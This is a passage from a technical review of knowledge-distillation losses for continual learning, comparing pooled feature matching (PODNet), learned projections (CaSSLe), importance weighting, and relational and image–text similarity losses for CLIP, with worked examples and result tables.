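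| Variant | What it adds up | Numbers compared |
|---|---|---|
| POD-pixel | Nothing | 4,096 |
| POD-channel | All channels at each position | 64 |
| POD-gap (global average) | All positions in each channel | 64 |
| POD-width | Each row of each channel | 512 |
| POD-height | Each column of each channel | 512 |
| POD-spatial | Rows and columns separately | 1,024 |

POD-channel lets activity move between channels but not across the image. POD-gap does the reverse. The other three lie between these and POD-pixel:

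$$L_{\text{width}} = \sum_{c,i}\Big(\sum_j A_{c,i,j} - \sum_j A'_{c,i,j}\Big)^2, \qquad L_{\text{height}} = \sum_{c,j}\Big(\sum_i A_{c,i,j} - \sum_i A'_{c,i,j}\Big)^2$$

$$L_{\text{spatial}} = L_{\text{width}} + L_{\text{height}}$$

A single channel on a 2-by-2 grid shows the difference. Suppose the teacher's top row is active and the student's bottom row is active instead:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad A' = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

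Both grids add up to 2, so POD-gap is zero. The row sums have changed from $(2,0)$ to $(0,2)$, so POD-width is $2^2 + 2^2 = 8$. The column sums are $(1,1)$ in both grids, so POD-height is zero and POD-spatial is $8 + 0 = 8$.

Now suppose that the student swaps one diagonal for the other:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad A' = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Every row and column adds up to 1 in both grids, so POD-gap and POD-spatial are zero. POD-pixel is 4, as it was for the moved row.

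The diagonal swap is one example of a change that the distillation loss does not penalize after pooling. An 8-by-8 grid has eight row sums and eight column sums, and since both sets add up to the same total, 15 of the 16 are independent. A channel's 64 activations can therefore change in 49 independent directions without increasing the distillation loss, and training on the new task can use any of them.

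Unlike these formulas, the working version from Douillard and colleagues squares each activation before adding, then scales the resulting vector of sums to length one. Squaring discards the sign, so an activation that flips from 3 to −3 does not change the loss. Scaling makes the loss depend only on the relative sizes of the sums.

For the final features, which have no grid, they use the squared distance between the two vectors after scaling each to length one. This loss, POD-flat, equals $2 - 2\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the vectors, so it is exactly twice Less-Forget. The combined loss over a network with $L$ stages is

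$$L_{\text{POD}} = \frac{\lambda_c}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L-1} L_{\text{spatial}}^{(\ell)} + \lambda_f L_{\text{flat}}$$

with $\lambda_c = 3$ and $\lambda_f = 1$ on CIFAR-100. They add it to the ordinary loss on the labels, after multiplying it by $\sqrt{N/n}$, where $N$ is the number of classes seen so far and $n$ the number in the current step. They credit this rule to Hou and colleagues, but the formula in the earlier paper has the number of new classes on top and the number of old classes underneath. When a 51st class arrives on its own, Douillard and colleagues' factor is 7.1 and the earlier paper's is 0.14. The first protects old features more strongly as old classes accumulate, and the second protects them less.

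### What produced PODNet's results

Douillard and colleagues tested the parts of their method on CIFAR-100. They trained on 50 classes, then added the other 50 one at a time, with 20 stored images per old class. The score is the average of the accuracies after each step. They classified test images both with the network's own head and by choosing the class whose stored images had mean features nearest to those of the test image.

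| Loss on intermediate layers | Nearest mean, with POD-flat | Nearest mean, without | Own head, with POD-flat | Own head, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3 | 41.6 | 53.0 | 40.8 |
| POD-pixel | 49.7 | 42.2 | 52.3 | 40.8 |
| POD-channel | 57.2 | 55.9 | 54.6 | 50.3 |
| POD-gap | 58.8 | 57.3 | 56.0 | 53.9 |
| POD-width | 60.9 | 61.3 | 57.5 | 57.5 |
| POD-height | 60.6 | 61.2 | 57.5 | 57.5 |
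| POD-spatial | 61.4 | 61.4 | 58.0 | 57.6 |

POD-spatial came first in every column, but its lead over POD-width and POD-height was less than a point, about the size of the variation between class orders. Its lead over POD-pixel, which matches every activation, was much larger. POD-pixel gave almost no benefit on its own and lowered the score when added to POD-flat.

With POD-flat already applied to the final features, adding POD-spatial on the intermediate layers raised accuracy by 8.1 points with the nearest-mean classifier and 5.0 points with the classification head. POD-flat made almost no difference to accuracy once POD-spatial was in use, apparently because keeping the intermediate layers stable also kept the final features stable enough.

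Douillard and colleagues also compared accuracy on the oldest and newest classes. Adding POD-spatial to POD-flat raised accuracy on the oldest classes by 7 points and lowered it on the newest by 0.2. Adding POD-pixel instead raised accuracy on the oldest by 5 points and lowered it on the newest by 2. These figures support the objection to strict matching, since POD-pixel hindered new learning more than POD-spatial did and protected the old classes less. Adding a Grad-CAM loss instead changed the POD-flat scores by less than a point.

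PODNet's classifier accounts for some of the result. Each class has ten weight vectors instead of one, and its score is an average of the cosines with all ten, weighted towards the closest. If the features shift, some of the ten may still fit. Replacing this classifier with a single-vector cosine one lowered accuracy by 4.7 points when classifying by nearest mean and by 2.3 when using the classifier head. Removing both distillation losses lowered it by about 20 and 17 points respectively, so distillation contributed much more.

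Stored examples also had a large effect. The table compares PODNet, using its own head, with UCIR and BiC. BiC distils outputs and then corrects the head's bias towards new classes.

| Stored images per old class | 5 | 20 | 50 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PODNet | 35.6 | 58.0 | 63.7 | 67.6 |
| UCIR | 22.2 | 49.3 | 57.0 | 66.0 |
| BiC | 20.8 | 47.1 | 55.0 | 67.5 |

With 20 old images per class, PODNet was almost 11 points ahead of the output-matching method, but with 200 the difference was only 0.15 points. The lead was also small when the 50 new classes arrived in just five groups of ten, with PODNet's head scoring 64.8 and UCIR's 64.0. So PODNet's advantage was greatest with many small steps and few old images, where forgetting was hardest to prevent. These three methods differ in more than their distillation losses, so the table can't isolate the effect of matching features.

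### Matching through a learned projection

Pooling determines in advance which feature changes the loss does not penalise. Another approach allows any change to the features, provided a small extra network can recover the old features from the new ones. Fini, Turrisi da Costa and colleagues (2021) developed it in *Self-Supervised Models are Continual Learners* for self-supervised learning, which uses no labels. A typical self-supervised method makes two altered copies of an image, for example by cropping and recolouring it, and trains the network to give both copies similar features. A linear probe then measures how useful the features are.

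There is no old head to keep working in this setting, so the features have no need to stay where they were. They only need to keep the old information. Fini and colleagues' method, CaSSLe, passes the student's features $h'$ through a predictor $g$, a network with two layers, and compares the result with the teacher's features $h$:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{SSL}}(h'_1, h'_2) + L_{\text{SSL}}(g(h'_1), h_1)$$

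The subscripts mark the two altered copies, and $L_{\text{SSL}}$ is the loss the self-supervised method already uses. If the student rotates or doubles its features, $g$ can learn to reverse the change, so the loss need not rise. But if the student sets the third feature to zero for every image, $g$ can't recover it unless it can be predicted from the other features, so the loss stays high.

Fini and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100, split into five groups of classes, with three self-supervised methods. They adapted Less-Forget and PODNet's loss to the same setting and reported linear-probe accuracies.

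| | SimCLR | Barlow Twins | BYOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 48.9 | 54.3 | 52.7 |
| PODNet's loss | 51.3 | 55.9 | 57.9 |
| Less-Forget | 52.5 | 56.4 | 58.6 |
| CaSSLe without the predictor | 52.6 | 57.3 | 58.6 |
| CaSSLe | 58.3 | 60.4 | 62.2 |
| All data at once | 65.8 | 70.9 | 70.5 |

Without its predictor, CaSSLe did about as well as Less-Forget, and the predictor added 3 to 6 points. Measured forgetting was at most 0.4 points under all the feature losses, so CaSSLe's advantage must come mostly from learning the new classes better. This is good evidence that direct matching holds back new learning, at least without labels. With Barlow Twins, part of the gap may instead arise because the two older losses scale features to length one, which conflicts with how Barlow Twins normalises them. CaSSLe needs roughly 30% more memory and training time.

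Hess and colleagues used the method as recently as 2026 in their self-supervised experiments, with a new, randomly initialised predictor at each stage.

Because CaSSLe's predictor is nonlinear, it might recover information that a linear probe could not. A linear projection gives a stronger guarantee. If a matrix $P$ maps the student's features $h'$ to the teacher's features $h$, so that $Ph' = h$, then any linear probe $w$ on the teacher's features is equivalent to the probe $P^{\top}w$ on the student's, however far the student's features have drifted.

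Carta and colleagues use linear projections because their student has two teachers. In their setting, separate devices each train a model on one task, and a central model has to absorb each new one without seeing its data. Asking one student to match both feature vectors exactly is impossible, since the teachers generally give different features for the same image. So they learn one matrix for each teacher:

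$$L = \lVert P_{\text{new}}h' - h_{\text{new}}\rVert^2 + (t-1)\,\lVert P_{\text{old}}h' - h_{\text{old}}\rVert^2$$

Here $t$ is the number of tasks so far, so the factor $t-1$ gives every task equal weight. Both matrices start as the identity. The student may still be unable to meet this looser requirement fully, because a student with 512 features can't linearly encode everything in two teachers whose features together vary in more than 512 directions.

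Adding this loss to output distillation raised accuracy from 77.5% to 80.5% on CIFAR-100 split into ten task-incremental groups of classes. The student's only input during distillation was heavily distorted crops of a single poster of animals. Carta and colleagues applied the loss to the logits as well as to a late layer, so the gain can't be attributed to feature matching alone.

### Weighting features by their importance

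A feature loss can also penalise each change according to how much harm it would do. Kang, Park and Han (2022), in *Class-Incremental Learning by Knowledge Distillation with Adaptive Feature Consolidation*, derive such weights channel by channel. Let $A_c$ be the teacher's grid for channel $c$ and $A'_c$ the student's. For a small change, the old task's loss rises by approximately

$$\Delta_c \approx \langle \nabla_{A_c} L_{\text{old}},\; A'_c - A_c\rangle$$

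where the brackets multiply matching entries and add them up. Computing this during training would take an extra backward pass through the teacher for every image. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a cheaper upper bound, which separates the gradient from the change:

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta_c] \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\lVert\nabla_{A_c} L_{\text{old}}\rVert^2\;\cdot\;\mathbb{E}\lVert A'_c - A_c\rVert^2}$$

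The first factor depends only on the teacher. Kang and colleagues compute it once, at the end of each stage, and store it as a single importance value $I_c$ per channel. The distillation loss is then

$$L_{\text{imp}} = \sum_c I_c\,\lVert A'_c - A_c\rVert^2$$

summed over the layers as well. Channels that matter to the old task have to stay close to the teacher's, and the others can change. Kang and colleagues kept PODNet's classifier and replaced its pooled loss with this one, and they report higher accuracy than earlier methods on standard datasets.

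This flexibility means the weighted loss can't preserve information that wasn't needed to predict the old labels, which is part of what a feature loss was meant to protect. In the three-feature example, the third feature has zero gradient and therefore zero importance, so the student can erase it without increasing the loss, just as it could under output matching. The weighted loss still penalises some changes that output matching allows, such as doubling an important feature and halving the head's weight on it.

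*Elastic Feature Consolidation for Cold Start Exemplar-Free Incremental Learning* (2024) applies the same idea to directions in the final features instead of whole channels, and stores no images. It deals with "cold starts", where the first task is too small to produce good features and later tasks have to change them substantially. It finds that penalising drift only along important directions leaves the network better able to learn than plain feature distillation. An extended version, *EFC++* (2025), also retrains the classifier separately, because drift makes the stored averages of old classes' features less and less reliable.

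### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

PODNet's scores are now mainly of historical interest. Xu and colleagues tested a range of distillation methods on CIFAR-100 with 2,000 stored images, starting from 50 classes and adding ten at a time. The best established method, WA, matches outputs and rescales the head's weights for new classes. It averaged 65.0%, about the same as the 64.8% that PODNet's head reached on that schedule in 2020. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different rules for storing images and Xu and colleagues did not run PODNet. In a separate test that started from ten classes, they added small trainable modules to WA, stored 7,327 images and obtained 75.0%.

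In *RETROFIT*, He, Lei and colleagues (2025) tested both PODNet and LwF on a very different problem, detecting malicious Android apps. They trained the detector one year at a time on data from 2014 to 2018 and stored no old apps. The table gives each method's F1 score on apps from earlier years. F1 combines the share of malicious apps found with the share of alarms that were correct, and has a maximum of 1.

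| After training on | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.901 | 0.825 | 0.621 | 0.656 |
| LwF | 0.920 | 0.840 | 0.735 | 0.656 |
| PODNet | 0.911 | 0.845 | 0.682 | 0.651 |
| RETROFIT | 0.935 | 0.926 | 0.882 | 0.877 |

LwF retained more than PODNet in 2017, but by 2018 neither did better on old apps than a detector with no protection against forgetting. Both also scored lower on that year's new apps, at about 0.92 compared with about 0.94 for the unprotected detector. RETROFIT merges small weight updates into the old model and distils outputs from whichever of the old and new models is reliably confident. It reached 0.940 on the new apps and kept far more of the old performance. The underlying detector was a plain multilayer network whose layers have no rows or columns, so the experiment shows how feature matching fared without replay but doesn't test PODNet's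 spatial pooling.

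## Losses that match similarities between examples or modalities

PODNet's pooled sums and CaSSLe's predictor both let the student's features change in some ways without a penalty. Relational distillation allows a different kind of change because it compares examples with each other. If the teacher's features for two photographs of cats are close together and those for a photograph of a lorry are far from both, the same should be true of the student's features, but the whole group can be anywhere in the feature space.

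Some uses of features depend only on how the features are positioned relative to one another. For instance, a search for the most similar image returns the same result if all the features rotate together.

Matching similarities between examples can still protect information that the old head doesn't use. Suppose the old head doesn't use the third feature, and the teacher's features are $(2,1,5)$ for an indoor photograph and $(2,1,0)$ for an outdoor one. Their cosine similarity is 0.41. If the student sets the third feature to zero for every image, the similarity rises to 1, so a loss on similarities increases even though the old head's probabilities stay the same.

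### Contrastive Representation Distillation

Tian, Krishnan and Isola (2020) proposed an early loss of this family in *Contrastive Representation Distillation* (CRD), for compressing large models into small ones. The KL divergence used in output matching adds up one term per class, and they argued that it therefore treats the output dimensions as independent and fails to transfer how the teacher's dimensions vary together. A student that matched the teacher's outputs exactly on every input, with enough varied classes, would acquire this structure anyway, by the theorem that Nielsen and colleagues restate. The objection therefore applies to approximate matches and to tasks with few classes. The bird experiment, where a student trained on KL divergence lost almost all information about the birds' attributes, is an example of approximate matching.

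CRD trains the student to make its features identifiable from the teacher's. A positive pair consists of the teacher's features $t$ and the student's features $s$ for the same image. A negative pair takes them from two different images. For every positive pair there are $N$ negative ones, and a scoring function $h(t,s)$ estimates the probability that a pair is positive. It passes both vectors through learned linear maps first, so the two networks need not have the same number of features. The loss is

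$$L_{\text{CRD}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{pos}}[\ln h(t,s)] \;-\; N\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{neg}}[\ln(1-h(t,s))]$$

Lowering this loss raises a guaranteed minimum on the mutual information $I(T;S)$, which measures how much the student's features reveal about the teacher's. By Bayes' rule, the true probability that a pair is positive is

$$P(\text{pos}\mid t,s) = \frac{p(t,s)}{p(t,s) + N\,p(t)\,p(s)}$$

Dropping $p(t,s)$ from the denominator can only make the fraction larger, so

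$$\ln P(\text{pos}\mid t,s) \le \ln\frac{p(t,s)}{p(t)\,p(s)} - \ln N$$

Averaged over positive pairs, the first term on the right is the mutual information. The true probability is also the $h$ that minimises the loss, and the part of the loss that comes from negative pairs is never below zero. Together these give, for any $h$,

$$I(T;S) \ge \ln N - L_{\text{CRD}}$$

Since the loss can't fall below zero, the guarantee can't exceed $\ln N$, which is 4.2 nats with 64 negatives and 9.7 with 16,384. Picking out one of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-100 takes 10.8 nats, so the method benefits from many negatives. Miles, Lopez-Rodriguez and Mikolajczyk (2022), in *Information Theoretic Representation Distillation*, criticise CRD and its successors for this because a large bank of stored features takes memory and computation. Part of their own loss compares the two networks' tables of similarities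 within a batch, which needs no bank.

High mutual information also doesn't guarantee that a linear head can use the student's features. Mutual information stays the same under any invertible transformation of those features, including one that no linear head could undo. CRD's linear maps discourage such transformations, but its bound on mutual information does not.

### How Co2L trains and preserves features

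*Co2L* (Cha, Lee and Shin, 2021) combines contrastive training with relational distillation in a continual learner that keeps a small store of old images. While learning features, the network has no head and consists of an encoder, which produces the features, and a two-layer projector, which maps them to a unit vector with fewer dimensions. The teacher's projected vector for image $i$ is $u_i$, and the student's is $u'_i$.

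To learn new classes, the student minimises an asymmetric version of the supervised contrastive loss:

$$L_{\text{asym}} = \sum_{i\in S}\frac{-1}{|P_i|}\sum_{j\in P_i}\ln\frac{\exp(u'_i\cdot u'_j/\tau)}{\sum_{k\ne i}\exp(u'_i\cdot u'_k/\tau)}$$

$P_i$ contains the other images in the batch with the same class as image $i$, and $\tau$ is a temperature. The loss pulls each image towards others of its class and pushes it away from the rest. In the symmetric version, the outer sum runs over the whole batch. Here $S$ contains only images from the current task, so stored images serve as negatives but never as image $i$. Cha and colleagues chose this to stop the network from overfitting to the few stored images.

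To preserve old features, the student matches a similarity vector for every image. The teacher's vector for image $i$ has one entry for each other image $j$ in the batch:

$$p_{ij} = \frac{\exp(u_i\cdot u_j/\kappa^*)}{\sum_{k\ne i}\exp(u_i\cdot u_k/\kappa^*)}$$

The student's entries $q_{ij}$ have the same form, with $u'$ in place of $u$ and a temperature $\kappa$ in place of $\kappa^*$. The instance-wise relation distillation loss is then

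$$L_{\text{IRD}} = -\sum_i\sum_{j\ne i}p_{ij}\ln q_{ij}$$

This is the cross-entropy from LwF, with the other images in the batch taking the place of the old classes. A training step runs as follows:

1. Draw $N$ images at random from the current task and the store combined.
2. Make two altered copies of each, by cropping, flipping and recolouring, which gives $2N$ inputs.
3. Pass all the inputs through the student and, from the second task on, through the frozen teacher as well.
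4. Compute $L_{\text{asym}}$ from the student's vectors, using only current-task images in the outer sum.
5. Compute $L_{\text{IRD}}$ from both networks' vectors, over all $2N$ inputs.
6. Add the two losses with equal weight and update the student.

At the end of the task, the student becomes the next teacher and some of the new images go into the store, with equal numbers per class.

If the teacher and student use different temperatures, relation distillation can change a student that has not drifted from its teacher. On CIFAR-10, Cha and colleagues set the teacher's temperature $\kappa^*$ to 0.01 and the student's temperature $\kappa$ to 0.2. Suppose that an image has only two others in its batch, and that its cosines with them are 0.90 and 0.85. The teacher's similarity vector is $(0.993, 0.007)$, but a student that is an exact copy of the teacher has the vector $(0.562, 0.438)$ because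 its temperature is higher. The loss therefore has a gradient that pulls the image towards its nearest neighbour. With these settings, relation distillation preserves which images are nearest and exaggerates their closeness, so some of its benefit may come from tightening clusters. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, both temperatures were 0.1, so an exact copy already minimises the loss.

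### A rotation that breaks the old head

Let the features of a cat image be $(1,0)$ and those of a dog image $(0,1)$. The old head reads the first coordinate as its score for "cat" and the second as its score for "dog", so it classifies both correctly. Now rotate all the features by 90 degrees anticlockwise:

| | Cat image | Dog image | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $(1,0)$ | $(0,1)$ | 0 |
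| After | $(0,1)$ | $(-1,0)$ | 0 |

Both vectors still have length one and are still at right angles, so their similarities and any loss computed from those similarities are unchanged. But the old head now gives the cat image 0 for "cat" and 1 for "dog", so it classifies the cat as a dog. It still classifies the dog image correctly, so accuracy falls to 50%.

A new head with weights $(0,1)$ for "cat" and $(-1,0)$ for "dog" recovers everything, as with shuffled features. In general, if two sets of vectors have the same dot products, some combination of rotation and reflection turns one set into the other. Relational distillation is stricter than CaSSLe's predictor here because it penalizes a stretch in one direction, which changes the similarities, while the predictor can undo the stretch.

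Co2L therefore has to train a new classifier after each task. Cha and colleagues freeze the encoder, discard the projector and train a linear classifier for 100 epochs on the latest task's images and the stored ones, sampling every class equally. Without the stored images, the classifier would have no examples of the old classes to train on.

Barletti, Biondi and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Supervised Distillation for Continual Representation Learning*, removed the freedom to rotate. Their loss compares the student's features with the teacher's directly:

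$$L_{\text{CSD}} = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_i\frac{1}{|P_i|}\sum_{j\in P_i}\ln\frac{\exp(h_i\cdot h'_j)}{\sum_{k\ne i}\exp(h_i\cdot h'_k)}$$

Here $B$ is the batch size, and $h_i$ and $h'_j$ are the teacher's and student's features. The teacher's features are fixed anchors, and training moves the student's features for each class towards that class's anchors. Rotating the student's features misaligns them with the anchors and raises the loss. Such a loss suits visual search, where a company might want to compare new queries with a catalogue that the old model has already indexed.

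They tested the method by retrieval, counting how often a test image's nearest neighbor in the test set belonged to the same class. After training on CIFAR-100 in two halves with no stored images, the average score was 63.4% for their method, 61.7% for LwF and 50.8% with no protection against forgetting. Their full loss also includes output distillation, so the 1.7-point gain over LwF measures what the method adds to output distillation.

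### What produced Co2L's results

Cha and colleagues split CIFAR-10 into five pairs of classes and measured class-incremental accuracy with and without relation distillation.

| Stored images used to train the features | Without distillation | With distillation | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.25 | 58.89 | 10.59% |
| 200 | 53.57 | 65.57 | 22.40% |

The absolute gains are 5.6 and 12.0 points. The runs in the first row used no stored images to learn the features, but they still used 200 stored images to train the final classifier.

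Without distillation, replay added an unusually small 0.3 points, probably because the asymmetric loss uses stored images only as negatives and so doesn't pull stored images of the same class together. Consistent with this, when Cha and colleagues let the network keep every old image, the asymmetric loss did worse than the symmetric one, and the gap closed as they gave distillation more weight. The 12 points therefore show how much relation distillation adds to this particular loss, and it might add less to a method that replays old images in the ordinary way. With distillation and 200 stored images, the asymmetric loss scored 65.6% and the symmetric one 60.5%.

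They also tried other ways of preserving the features, keeping the asymmetric loss.

| Matched quantity | Layer | 200 stored images | 500 stored images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarities | Encoder | 53.4 | 61.7 |
| Feature vectors, squared distance | Encoder | 56.3 | 62.8 |
| Feature vectors, squared distance | Projector | 53.1 | 57.5 |
| Similarities (Co2L) | Projector | 65.6 | 74.3 |

With 200 stored images, only matching similarities at the projector gave a large gain. Matching similarities at the encoder or vectors at the projector did no better than no distillation. Cha and colleagues suggest that matching similarities at the projector works because the contrastive loss acts on the same similarities in the same space. The result is surprising in one way, because the final classifier uses the encoder's features, and these could in principle change without changing the projected vectors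 if the projector changed too. The comparison is also uneven, because Cha and colleagues searched for good settings for Co2L but describe no such search for the alternatives.

Contrastive training itself seems to account for some of the retention. In a separate test, Cha and colleagues trained two networks without any protection against forgetting, one contrastively and the other with an ordinary classification loss. They then trained a new head for each on data from every task so far. Average accuracy on the earlier tasks was 66.5% with the contrastive features and 21.8% with the features from the classification loss.

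Co2L's distillation term adds 12 points to its accuracy, but the complete system only narrowly outperformed DER++, a strong method that matches outputs. DER++ replays stored images with their labels and the logits the network gave them earlier. With 200 stored images, Co2L reached 65.6% and DER++ reached 64.9%. With 500, the figures were 74.3% and 72.7%.

### When the output is a table of similarities

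CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has one encoder for images and another for text, trained so that an image and its caption get similar vectors. To classify a photograph, a user writes a phrase such as "a photo of a cat" for each class, and CLIP picks the phrase whose vector has the highest cosine with the image's vector. The probability of text $j$ for image $i$ is

$$P(j\mid i) = \frac{\exp(\cos(a_i,b_j)/\tau)}{\sum_k\exp(\cos(a_i,b_k)/\tau)}$$

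where $a_i$ is the image vector, $b_j$ the text vector and $\tau$ a temperature. The text vectors do the job of the head's weights. A table with a row for each image and a column for each text is therefore a table of logits and, at the same time, a table of similarities between examples. For image–text pairs, output-level and relational distillation become the same operation, and the main choice left is which texts to use as columns. LwF uses the class names of earlier tasks. Cross-modal distillation can use any captions.

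Similarities between two images, or between two texts, never enter CLIP's output, so matching them remains purely a constraint on the representation. Stack the teacher's image vectors, scaled to length one, as the rows of a matrix $A$ and its text vectors as the rows of $B$, and mark the student's with a prime. Woo, Park and Kim (2026), in *COMET*, use all three kinds of similarity:

$$L_{\text{image}} = \lVert A'A'^{\top} - AA^{\top}\rVert_F^2, \qquad L_{\text{text}} = \lVert B'B'^{\top} - BB^{\top}\rVert_F^2$$

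$$L_{\text{cross}} = \frac{T^2}{2n}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{KL}(p_i^{\text{row}}\,\|\,q_i^{\text{row}}) + \sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathrm{KL}(p_j^{\text{col}}\,\|\,q_j^{\text{col}})\right]$$

A batch contains $n$ image–text pairs. The row distributions come from a softmax at temperature $T$ over the texts for each image, and the column distributions come from a softmax over the images for each text. The total loss is $L_{\text{image}} + L_{\text{text}} + 0.2\,L_{\text{cross}}$.

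Each term penalises changes that another would miss:

| Change in the student | Image–image | Text–text | Image–text |
|---|---|---|---|
| All image and text vectors rotate together | Same | Same | Same |
| Only the image vectors rotate | Same | Same | Different |
| Two images merge along a direction no text uses | Different | Same | Same |

In the cat and dog example, let the text vectors also be $(1,0)$ for "cat" and $(0,1)$ for "dog". If both encoders rotate by 90 degrees, the cat image and the word "cat" both move to $(0,1)$, so CLIP still labels the image correctly and there is no classifier to retrain. If only the image encoder rotates, the cat image moves to the vector for "dog" and CLIP mislabels it, even though neither $L_{\text{image}}$ nor $L_{\text{text}}$ changes.

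The last row of the table can be illustrated with text vectors $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$ and image vectors $(0.6,0,0.8)$ and $(0.6,0,-0.8)$. Both images have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the first text and 0 with the second. Moving the second image onto the first would leave these image–text similarities unchanged but would raise the similarity between the two images from −0.28 to 1. The move lies in the null space of the text vectors, which play the same role here as the weights of the old head.

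Ni, Wei and colleagues (2023) introduced one of the first such losses for continual training, Mod-X, in *Continual Vision-Language Representation Learning with Off-Diagonal Information*. They concluded that CLIP forgets because the vectors of each modality rotate and because image and text vectors rotate by different amounts. Mod-X trains the new model to match the previous model's table of image–text similarities on the current data, including the off-diagonal entries for mismatched pairs. It doesn't copy the previous model's row for an image if that model preferred the wrong caption.

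*Preventing Zero-Shot Transfer Degradation in Continual Learning of Vision-Language Models* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2023) introduces ZSCL, which aims to preserve what CLIP could do before learning any new tasks, so the teacher is the original CLIP throughout. The student matches the teacher's image–text similarities on a separate collection of reference images and texts, and ZSCL also averages the student's weights over the course of training. A common test is to train CLIP on eleven image datasets in turn and measure its accuracy on each dataset before training reaches it. The original CLIP averages 69.4%, ZSCL 68.1% and LwF 56.9%. The 11-point gap between ZSCL and LwF doesn't isolate the effect of the matching target, because the two methods also differ in their teacher and their data.

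### The choice of reference data

CLIP's developers trained it on a huge private collection of captioned images, so a continual learner can't replay the originals and needs other inputs for comparing the two models. In *Stabilizing the Modality Gap*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested several kinds of input. They used an image–text loss in both directions and trained on the same eleven datasets in a different order. In the table, "unseen" is accuracy on datasets before training reaches them, and "final" is accuracy on all eleven at the end.

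| Reference data | Unseen | Final |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 ImageNet images | 65.2 | 87.6 |
| 1,000 synthetic images | 64.0 | 86.3 |
| Current training data | 64.2 | 83.1 |

Computing the distillation loss on the current training data lowered final accuracy by 4.5 points. This is probably because the teacher is the original CLIP, so the loss pulls the student back towards CLIP's original predictions for the classes being learned. Replacing this teacher with the model from the previous stage made a difference of at most 0.4 points.

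Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Stage Knowledge Integration of Vision-Language Models for Continual Learning*, also found that the choice of teacher mattered little. Their method uses only current training data and learns from both the original CLIP and the previous model, giving more weight to whichever differs more from the student on a given image. Dropping either teacher lowered each score by at most 0.6 points.

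Woo and colleagues report a much stronger dependence on reference data. Their full method averaged 76.1% with 10,800 captioned web images, but 68.1% with 5,000 and 68.4% with 1,000. They interpret this as diminishing returns beyond a few thousand images, but almost all the improvement came from the increase from 5,000 to 10,800. Replacing the captioned images with the same number from ImageNet gave 68.6%. All three lower figures are below the 73.9% their system reached without distillation. Since COMET also uses the reference images to decide which part of the system should handle a test image, a poor set may also hurt performance by making that decision less accurate.

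### Which similarities carried the gain

Peng and colleagues compared the image–text loss with plain feature matching, combining each with null-space projection, which restricts changes to the weights. If $X$ holds a layer's inputs on old tasks, one per row, any change $\Delta W$ with $X\Delta W = 0$ doesn't alter the layer's response to those inputs. The weights attached to always-black border pixels could change freely for the same reason. Old inputs usually have some component in every direction, so Peng and colleagues allow changes along the directions where those components are smallest. To find these directions, they store one summary matrix per layer and no old images.

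| Method | Unseen | Average over all stages | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature matching | 58.8 | 68.5 | 76.9 |
| Image–text matching | 64.0 | 72.7 | 80.7 |
| Projection | 61.3 | 73.4 | 86.5 |
| Projection and feature matching | 61.5 | 73.7 | 87.1 |
| Projection and image–text matching | 65.2 | 76.4 | 87.6 |

Projection helped most with retaining tasks already learned, while image–text matching helped most on datasets not yet learned. On those datasets, adding image–text matching to projection improved results by 3.9 points, compared with 0.2 for adding feature matching. Peng and colleagues attribute the difference to feature matching being too strict. They did not test image–image or text–text terms.

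They also tracked the modality gap, the average distance between an image and its own caption:

$$\mathrm{GAP} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos(a_i,b_i)$$

The gap is about 0.3 for the original CLIP on a standard set of captioned photographs. Methods whose gap fluctuated during training on other tasks also lost more accuracy, and the paper's own method had the steadiest gap. ZSCL did well on the unseen datasets but got worse at matching photographs to captions, so good scores on the standard test don't guarantee that the whole space is intact. The gap is a rough indicator because it is an average over correct pairs, and it can hold steady while an image moves closer to another image's caption.

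Zhang and colleagues tested three losses one at a time on the eleven datasets. Accuracy on unseen datasets was 63.9% with feature matching, 64.5% with image–text matching, and 66.5% with matching how similar each image is to the average image of each class. All three together gave 67.1%, so the similarities among images accounted for most of the gain. However, this loss compares both models with the same class averages, so it penalises rotation, unlike Co2L's loss. Part of its advantage could come from that shared reference.

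COMET gives the most complete and strangest breakdown. It trains a separate small CLIP-type network, called an expert, for each of ten datasets, and uses a learned rule to decide when to merge experts. Each test image is sent to one or two experts. The frozen teacher is the larger original CLIP.

| Similarities matched | Average over all stages | Final |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.9 | 85.6 |
| Image–image | 68.2 | 78.2 |
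| Text–text | 64.8 | 75.1 |
| Image–text | 59.9 | 74.5 |
| Image–image and text–text | 68.8 | 80.7 |
| Image–image and image–text | 64.5 | 76.6 |
| Text–text and image–text | 60.4 | 63.5 |
| All three | 75.4 | 87.6 |

The image–image term worked best alone, and removing it from the full set lowered the score the most. But every partial set scored 5 to 14 points lower on average than training without distillation, and only the full set scored higher, by 1.5 points. Woo and colleagues conjecture that when only some of the similarities are fixed, the others have to change more to fit the new task. A measurement of drift is partly consistent with this. On the two datasets with the largest reductions, adding the image–image and text–text terms to the image–text term cut the average change in an image's vector by 48% and 39%.

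Merging could also explain some of the drops in the average. When Woo and colleagues changed only the rule for merging experts, the average fell as low as 58.4%, and their breakdown by similarity term doesn't include the number of experts each version kept. A similarity term could therefore lower the average substantially by making the experts more similar under the merging rule, even if the term isn't a bad way to preserve features.

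The image–text loss is nearly the same in the two methods, but it raises the average by 3 points in one and lowers it by 14 in the other. Peng and colleagues train part of CLIP's image encoder, so the student starts identical to the original teacher, while COMET's experts are smaller networks whose similarities differ from the teacher's from the start. Such ablations measure a term's effect in one system, with its own loss weights, data and routing. They can't show how the same term would perform in another system, or whether an equally well-tuned loss on outputs would have helped as much.

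### Similarities alongside logits

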